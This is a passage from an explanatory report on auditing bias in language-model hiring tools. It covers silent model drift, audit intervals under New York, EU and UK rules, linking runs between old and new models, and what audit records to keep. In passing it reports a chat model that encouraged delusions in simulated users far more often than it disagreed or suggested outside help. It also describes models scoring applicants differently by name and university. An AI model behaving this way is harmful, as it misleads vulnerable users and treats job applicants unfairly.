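| Gemma | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean less bias. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so the first two Gemma models did no better than guessing. The third may simply have been better at answering the questions. On the other fairness benchmark, which asks the model to choose between two sentences, all 12 models scored between 49.5% and 58.3%. Fan and colleagues used only 200 questions per benchmark. Their models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the large commercial models that most employers use.

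### How far the direction persists

The main results of Facchini's audit and Vasilyev's daily ratings were large effects that changed in size but kept their direction. Small effects are much less likely to keep theirs, since a modest change can reverse them. In Facchini's 2025 run, gpt-4.1 gave slightly more to founders with Han Chinese and Latin American names than to those with White American names, and by October 2026 it gave them slightly less.

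Racial gaps in hiring tests are also often small. In the callback test by Gao, Jiang and Yan, the gap changed direction between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models, so the persistence of an elite-university premium is weak evidence that a racial gap in hiring will keep its direction.

Large effects can also reverse. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 tests of gpt-5-chat-latest with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark. Both sets of tests used the same 14 opening messages from the simulated user. In August, harmful behaviour was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor.

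A change in the test probably doesn't explain the reversal, because results for chatgpt-4o-latest stayed about the same over the same two months. Kirgis and colleagues describe the version of gpt-5-chat-latest as unchanged, but that name is an alias, so the result is probably product drift. With only 14 conversations per model on each date, the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a reversal this large.

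This result may differ from Facchini's because of what the providers were trying to change. During those months, news reports and lawsuits about chatbots that encouraged delusions gave OpenAI a strong reason to correct this behaviour. Providers probably have less reason to correct a preference for Harvard graduates, since the law doesn't protect education as it does race or sex. If this explanation is right, a bias that attracts public criticism is more likely to shrink or reverse between audits than one that few people have noticed.

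## When to audit again and how to link old and new results

A measured gap can stay steady for a year or reverse within two months, so no single interval between audits suits every model. Some jurisdictions set an interval by law and let employers decide the rest of the schedule.

### What the law requires

New York City has the most definite rule. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool without a recent bias audit. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) says the employer must complete the audit no more than a year before using the tool for hiring or promotion. On that wording, model changes don't affect whether an audit is recent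 enough, so an audit completed on March 1 could still count the following February even if the provider redirected the alias to a different model on March 10.

The European Union's AI Act sets no interval between audits. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Article 72, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, requires the "provider", the company that supplies such a system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks. In the hiring example, the provider is the firm that sells the scoring software, or the employer if it built the software itself, and usually not the firm that runs the language model.

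*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also moved the European Union's main high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, but it covers the section that defines which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty probably can't apply to a hiring tool before December 2027. Even then, a tool already on the market comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a tool is a significant change.

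The Act has one rule that depends on changes instead of dates. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" must go through a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It doesn't mention a different language model, which could affect an applicant's score far more than either.

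The UK government's *AI Insights* (2026), which is guidance, not law, recommends the most demanding timetable. It calls for monthly automated testing for medium-risk uses of language models and continuous monitoring for high-risk ones. For critical uses, it adds an assessment for each release and a monthly external audit. Employment screening starts at high risk, and open-ended output raises the level by one step. A tool that only scores applicants would therefore need continuous monitoring. If it also wrote assessments of them, it would count as a critical use and need a monthly external audit as well.

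None of these rules requires a quarterly audit. Employers choose that interval, and they can judge whether it is suitable by how often models change.

### How often a model changes between audits

If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. Chauvin and colleagues found 11 suspected changes in 13 combined years of tracking at the hosting company Chutes, or about 0.8 per service per year. At Fireworks, they found 9 in 4.1 years, or about 2.2.

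| Changes per year | At least one in a quarter | At least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Chutes) | 18% | 55% |
| 2.2 (Fireworks) | 42% | 89% |

At either rate, a service is more likely than not to have changed within a year of its audit. OpenAI's own services had no suspected changes in 6.9 years of tracking, but this doesn't prove that the rate is zero. At 0.43 changes a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no changes in that time. The chance of a change would be 10% in a quarter and 35% in a year.

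The formula assumes that changes are independent and equally likely on every service. But three of the nine changes at Fireworks happened on one service, so most services there probably changed less often than the table suggests, and a few more often.

Most of the changes may also have had no effect on bias. If changes occurred at the Fireworks rate and one in five affected the group gap, the chance of at least one such change would be 10% in a quarter and 36% in a year. The real share is unknown, because Chauvin and colleagues did not measure bias.

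### Calendar audits, triggered audits and small checks

Audits on fixed dates are easy to budget for and easy for a regulator to verify. They can also find changes that detectors missed and providers didn't announce. But the dates don't depend on when the model changes, so a change at a random time goes unmeasured for half the interval between audits, on average. That is about six and a half weeks with quarterly audits and six months with annual ones.

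A triggered audit follows a known or suspected change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini recommends running one after a retirement notice, an announced redirect or a change in the model's fingerprint. Chauvin and colleagues likewise see their 14-cent method as a first check whose alerts can lead to a fuller investigation. However, no audit will run if the trigger misses the change. For example, a new filter that reacts only to job applications would come with no notice and set off no alarm.

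The employer can also measure the gap itself continuously on a small scale. Suppose the auditor sends the same 50 pairs every week, and repeated answers to a request have a variance of 100, as in the earlier example. Variation in the answers then gives each week's gap a standard error of √(2 × 100/50), or 2 points. *AI Insights* recommends plotting these gaps on a *control chart*, which marks the range expected from past results and raises an alert when new results stay outside it.

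With limits at three standard errors, the chart would give a false alarm about once every seven years. It would have about a 50% chance of detecting a 6-point jump in the first week. A 2-point rise would take 44 weeks on average to detect, and the employer's 0.9-point rise would take even longer. Averaging a quarter's 13 checks cuts the standard error to about 0.55 points, which is still too large to detect a 0.9-point change reliably.

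This table compares the costs, assuming that a full audit takes 20,000 requests:

| Timetable | Requests per year | Average wait before an audit measures a change |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | 20,000 | 6 months |
| Quarterly audit | 80,000 | 6.5 weeks |
| Annual audit, plus one after each detected change | 36,000 at 0.8 changes a year; 64,000 at 2.2 | Days if a detector or notice reveals the change, otherwise up to a year |
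| Weekly check of 50 pairs | 5,200 | A week or two for very large changes, much longer for small ones |

For most employers, the third timetable is better than quarterly audits alone. It costs less at both rates, meets New York's one-year limit, and schedules full audits for when the model is most likely to have changed. The annual audit covers changes that the detector misses. An employer has more reason to audit every quarter if it can't use a detector because its provider hides log probabilities and its model rejects temperature 0.

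The employer should write down in advance which events trigger an audit. Otherwise, it could skip an audit when it expects bad results after an update. It should repeat each triggered audit about a week later, because some changes are temporary. In Vasilyev's daily ratings, Claude Opus 5's unusual answers appeared and disappeared within a week.

### Linking runs

When an employer moves to a new model, the old model's last audit is usually compared with the new model's first. These audits may be three months apart, so the difference combines the effect of the new model with everything else that changed in between. In a *linking run*, the auditor separates these effects by sending the same prompts to both models on the same days, in random order, while both are still available.

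In the hiring example, the auditor would send the usual applications and names to both the old and the new model over five working days, randomly choosing which model receives each request first. If a judge model scores written assessments, the auditor would mix the two models' answers before sending them to the judge, so that a change in the judge affects both equally.

Suppose the old model had a gap of 1.5 points in March. In a linking run in May, the gap is 1.8 for the old model and 2.6 for the new one. The employer then switches, and in June the new model's gap is 2.4. The total rise of 0.9 splits into three parts:

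(1.8 − 1.5) + (2.6 − 1.8) + (2.4 − 2.6) = 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.2

The middle part, 0.8 points, is the effect of switching models. The other two parts combine chance with any version drift in the old model before May and in the new model after that. Without the linking run, the employer would know only the total.

Random order matters because a model's results can shift within hours, as those of gpt-5.6-sol did during Facchini's September run. If another model had been tested during only one half of that run, the comparison would have depended on the hour. Facchini recommends that future studies alternate between models and randomise the order. A fault could still distort the comparison by affecting only one model, since a provider may run them on different servers. Spreading the requests over several days makes a short fault less likely to dominate the result.

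The two models may not accept the same settings. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 where possible, but Claude Fable 5.1 didn't accept a temperature, and hidden reasoning couldn't be turned off in the newer Gemini models. The auditor should give each model the settings that the employer uses or plans to use, and report the result as the effect of the whole switch, including the settings.

A linking run also works for a new judge or a new set of prompts, but the auditor should use the result differently than for a new model. If a new judge adds 0.6 points to every gap, that is an artefact, and the auditor can subtract it to continue the old series. If a new model adds 0.8 points, applicants face a larger gap, and subtracting the increase would hide the change the audit is meant to detect.

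The best time for a linking run is when the successor comes out, before any retirement notice. Google released gemini-3.8-flash and, five weeks later, redirected gemini-3.7-flash requests to it without announcing the change. An auditor who waited for an announcement would have missed the five weeks in which the two models could be compared.

### When the old model is gone

The best substitute is another working copy of the model, hosted by another cloud company or, if the model is open-weight, run on the auditor's own hardware. To check whether the copy behaves like the service the employer used, the auditor can send it the March prompts and compare its answers with the saved ones.

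For a closed model, only the provider can do this. *Auditing a Moving Target* notes that Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' parameters for as long as the company exists. An auditor could therefore, in principle, still make comparisons with a Claude model after it is retired, but would need Anthropic to run the model.

If no copy is available, the auditor can still send the March prompts to the new model and score both the March answers and the new ones with the current judge. This removes differences in the prompts and the scoring, but not the effect of time. Three of Facchini's four comparisons have the same limit. To check whether the test itself has shifted, the auditor can compare results from an open-weight model that was run unchanged on both dates.

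If the prompts or answers from March are missing too, the auditor should start a new series and mark the break in any chart, because a line from 1.5 to 2.4 would suggest a trend that nobody has measured.

### What to record

A repeat audit can depend heavily on records that seem unimportant when they are made. In Facchini's audit, the software had saved every prompt in 2025. A year later, Facchini could confirm that the wording was the same by comparing each file's *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents.

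The missing model names from 2025 were harder to make up for. For three of the four models, the providers' bills showed about the same amount of input text as the study's own files, but no billing record survived for gpt-4.1, the model for which one was most needed.

Keeping the raw answers lets auditors recover any that a scoring program may reject. In Facchini's three rounds, 251 of the 248,400 answers didn't follow the required format. One model's faulty answers were concentrated among founders with minority names and less prestigious universities, so dropping them would have slightly biased the results. Facchini recovered all 251 from the raw text with a fixed rule, and a colleague who coded them separately agreed on every one.

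An audit record should contain at least the following:

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact text of every request, including the system prompt, with a hash |
| Identity cues | The names or other cues, how the auditor chose them, and which application each one went with |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, access route, and any setting left at its default |
| Model | The identifier requested, the model name returned, and any fingerprint |
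| Timing | The date and time of each request, and the order of the requests |
| Answers | The full text of every answer, including refusals, errors and repeated attempts |
| Scoring | The code, the scale and rounding rules, the judge model and its instructions, and every judge score |

Keeping all audit data can conflict with privacy law. The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, lets employers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Files on invented applicants avoid this problem, so an auditor can keep them indefinitely and use real applicants' data only for checks that need it.

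These records also determine how the auditor can word the result. The auditor could defensibly write, "On June 10, 2026, the model served under this identifier, with these settings, scored applications with White names 2.4 points higher than the same applications with Black names." The statement should also give the margin of error and identify the names and applications used. The auditor can't promise that the gap will be 2.4 points in July. The auditor can give the date of the next planned audit, but should not call it an expiry date, because the result may stop being accurate much earlier.

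### Would Facchini's proposals work?

Facchini advises auditors and also argues for changes in policy. The argument rests on a theory that Facchini calls *evidence anchoring*, which considers whether the bias found in an audit belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and who controls changes to the model. The provider controls changes to served models, so the employer has to answer for a system that someone else can alter. Facchini proposes auditing classes of models, recording the model version in every response, and requiring a new audit when a model changes.

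**Auditing a class of models.** If all the leading models share a bias, evidence about the class should stay useful after any one model is replaced. Facchini's data support this for the direction of the elite premium, but not for its size. Across the 36 combinations of model and pitch, the average premium was 0.49 standard deviations. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.17 for gpt-5.6-sol to 0.72 for Claude Fable 5.1. Given the variation Facchini reports, the premium for a new combination would usually fall between about 0.07 and 0.91. An employer that used the class average for gpt-5.6-sol would have overstated that model's premium almost threefold.

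A regulator that limits a gap or an impact ratio therefore can't rely on the class average. Even the evidence on direction may not carry over to smaller biases, such as racial gaps in hiring, since Facchini chose the elite premium because it was large and appeared in every model.

Cost is another obstacle. Testing six models on six pitches took 36 times as many requests as testing one model on one pitch. A regulator or an industry association could pay for a broad test once and publish the results. Employers could then see which biases to look for, but each would still have to measure the gap in its own model.

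Facchini proposes that each response include a version record with the identifier requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system. This would add very little to the cost of a request, but providers have other reasons to resist it. A detailed record could reveal when they switch to a cheaper numerical format or send some requests to a smaller model, and it would give customers evidence for complaints.

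Someone would also have to decide which changes produce a new fingerprint. If the fingerprint changed with every software update, employers would get so many alerts that they would ignore them, but one tied only to the model's parameters would miss new filters and faulty servers. Claude's premium rose in five weeks while the returned model name stayed the same, so recording the name alone would not have helped. The name is still worth recording because it would immediately reveal redirects such as Google's, as long as the provider reports it honestly.

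**Requiring a new audit after each change** fits the evidence best, since elapsed time predicts changes so poorly. But if customers must pay for an audit after every announced change, providers have a reason to announce fewer changes, and employers have a reason not to look for unannounced ones. A yearly audit, required whether or not anything has changed, limits how much either can gain this way. Regulators would also need to exempt urgent repairs from any notice period, so that providers can fix dangerous faults immediately.

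Facchini found no notice period in the AI Act for changes to the model behind a high-risk system, but the Act offers a way to create one by contract. Article 25(4) requires the company that supplies a high-risk system and the firm that supplies its language model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments made breaches of this article punishable by fines. The company could use the agreement to ask for advance notice of changes and a few weeks of access to both the old and new models, so that it can do a linking run. A small software firm may have little power to insist on such terms with OpenAI or Google, so much will depend on what information regulators accept as "necessary".
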